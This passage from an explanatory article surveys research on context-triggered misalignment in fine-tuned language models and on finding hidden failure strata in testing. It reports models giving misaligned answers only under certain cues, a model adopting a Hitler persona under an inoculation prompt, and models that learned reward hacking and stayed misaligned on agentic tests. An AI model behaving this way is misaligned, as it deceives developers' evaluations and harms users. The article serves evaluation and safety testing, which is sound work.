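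| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Materials for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The result for 10,000 harmless chats is the weakest. Dubiński and colleagues describe the rate as ten times higher with the cue, but over three training runs that means roughly 10 answers out of 2,400 with the cue, compared with one without it. The teaching cue also had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

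One way to rewrite training prompts is inoculation prompting. Developers add a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad examples during training, then remove it. This is meant to make the model associate the bad behavior with that prompt and behave normally without it. But harmless prompts can bring the behavior back. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with this method, it also misbehaved with a system prompt describing it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code didn't misbehave with that prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the result.

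The cues can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect. Results also varied between training runs. With one prompt about being funny, some models gave the name 90% of the time and others never did.

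The three methods still help somewhat. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time without a cue and 65% with one, and mixing in harmless chats lowers both rates. Training a model on its own answers also helped in one test. Under the inoculation prompt, misalignment was 11.6% for GPT-4.1 trained on its own false trivia answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers.

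The researchers trained all of these models on deliberately bad data and knew which cues to try. The experiments show that a standard test can miss such a context, but not how often released models have one.

A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues comes closer to ordinary practice. As Dubiński and colleagues report, it examined models that had learned reward hacking in a realistic version of Anthropic's training. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Learning to do this had made the models more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but on agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks, the rate was still up to 70% of its earlier level. A developer who tested only in chat would have missed the remaining misalignment.

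Inoculation prompting worked better in that study, reducing misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But the tests didn't include the inoculation prompt, so they can't rule out misbehavior when a similar prompt appears.

### When the training data are harmless

Filtering out bad examples doesn't solve the problem. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on advice that was appropriate in its context. Farmers, for example, have good reasons to select animals by sex. The researchers then asked the models about contexts where the same behavior would be wrong, such as hiring. The table shows the share of misaligned responses from Llama 3 8B before and after training on the animal-breeding examples.

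| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality among people | 3.4% | 51.1% |
| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% |
| Standard emergent misalignment questions | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests | 3.3% | 3.3% |

In all four models, misalignment on gender equality questions rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after it. Training on examples where sharing or keeping data was appropriate, such as research data, raised misalignment on privacy questions from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. In the third experiment, which used factual accounts of risky acts such as animals jumping from cliffs, misalignment on human safety questions rose by about 11 points in the Qwen models and at most 6.3 in the Llama models. Scores on the three general benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would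 have missed these increases.

Adding general safety data didn't reliably fix the privacy problem, even with 4,000 safety examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. Adding just 50 good answers to privacy questions returned the rate to its starting level. This remedy takes few examples, but developers can use it only if they know which context is affected.

The high rates partly reflect how the researchers built the test. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each test question to match a training example, and another model then made the questions harder. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates but left them well above their starting level.

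The researchers also found a milder version of the effect with Dolly, an existing public dataset. They picked 391 examples that involved choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid to prevent a flat tire. Training on these raised misalignment on questions about fairness between groups more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. But they had again written the test questions to match the training examples, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem.

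### Searching for hidden strata

Medical imaging researchers met this problem before language-model testers did. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized groups of cases that can affect a model's performance. One example is a program that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In 80% of the positive scans, the patient already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. The program ranked a random positive scan above a random negative one 94% of the time when the positive scan showed a drain, but only 77% of the time when it didn't. The scans without drains matter more, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

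Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but this works only for subgroups they think of. When a radiologist used this method for hip fractures, a program that detected 98.1% of all fractures turned out to detect only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Experts can also look for patterns in a model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains.

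The third way is clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar cases and analysts compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the positive scans in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on a set of bone X-rays, clustering barely separated the known subgroups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) later found that automatic searches can reveal gaps in medical image classifiers, but that the groups they find remain hard to validate.

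Testers of language models can convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, cluster the requests, and read the responses in the clusters with the highest failure rates. They should cluster the safe cases along with the failures, because a cluster's failure rate depends on both. But clustering can't find a context that is missing from the data.

Developers can look for missing contexts by modeling test prompts on the training data. They can list the subjects, formats and system prompts that recur in it, then add each of these cues to a set of standard questions. Testing 50 cues with eight questions, and collecting 100 answers to each combination, would take 40,000 responses. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the training data. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest using SURF, a tool described by Murray and colleagues in 2026, to look for unintended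 behavior that arises from the structure of the training data.

When the training data are harmless, developers instead have to look for related subjects where the trained behavior would be wrong. Bakman and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of the training and test questions were very similar. Developers could try searching for requests that the model represents similarly to its training examples, although the study didn't test this as a search method.

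Real use can include contexts that no tester would think of, and in March 2026 NIST described a growing need to monitor AI systems after release. Random samples of traffic contain few rare cases, but clustering can help find them. Suppose the context that makes up 0.1% of traffic, where the model fails half the time, forms its own cluster, one of 100 clusters of very different sizes. Testing ten prompts from each cluster takes 1,000 prompts, and the chance of missing the failure falls from 61% with a random sample of that size to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the algorithm instead merges the context into a large cluster, the advantage disappears. Past traffic also can't include contexts that will arise only with new customers or new tools.

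### Why a discovered stratum needs fresh data

Even 50 named strata can produce false alarms, and a search can cover far more groups. Suppose a tester records 30 features of 1,000 requests, such as whether a request mentions a child or contains a list, and each feature appears in about 14% of them. The features form 435 pairs, and about 20 requests contain both features of any given pair. If the model fails 5% of the time regardless of context, about seven of these 435 groups of requests will contain four or more failures.

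The tester can probably think of a plausible explanation for each of the seven. Retesting the seven on the same responses would only reproduce the chance results that made them stand out. Correcting for multiple comparisons is also difficult, because a tester who reads through transcripts doesn't know how many patterns might have caught their attention.

A real stratum will usually look worse in the data used to find it than in new data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't describe using separate scans to find the chest-drain pattern and to measure it, so the gap between 94% and 77% may be somewhat too large. The gap is unlikely to be entirely due to chance, since a drain is easy to see and most of the positive scans had one. Their clustering method also selects clusters with very different error rates, so that difference can't confirm that a cluster matters. The share of scans with drains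 in each cluster is better evidence, because the algorithm didn't use the drain labels.

To confirm a stratum, testers should first write a description that someone else could apply, such as "medical requests that mention a child". They should then collect or write new prompts that fit it, without looking at how the model responds, and choose the failure rate that would count as confirmation. Rerunning the original prompts shows only that the model fails on those prompts. Testers can also set aside half their data before searching, but a rare stratum may have too few cases in that half.

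New prompts can confirm that the failure rate is high without showing why. If a model fails on requests about fishing trips, the cause could be fish, travel or the casual wording. Testers can separate these with matched prompts that change one feature at a time, such as a request about a fishing trip and an otherwise identical request about a road trip.
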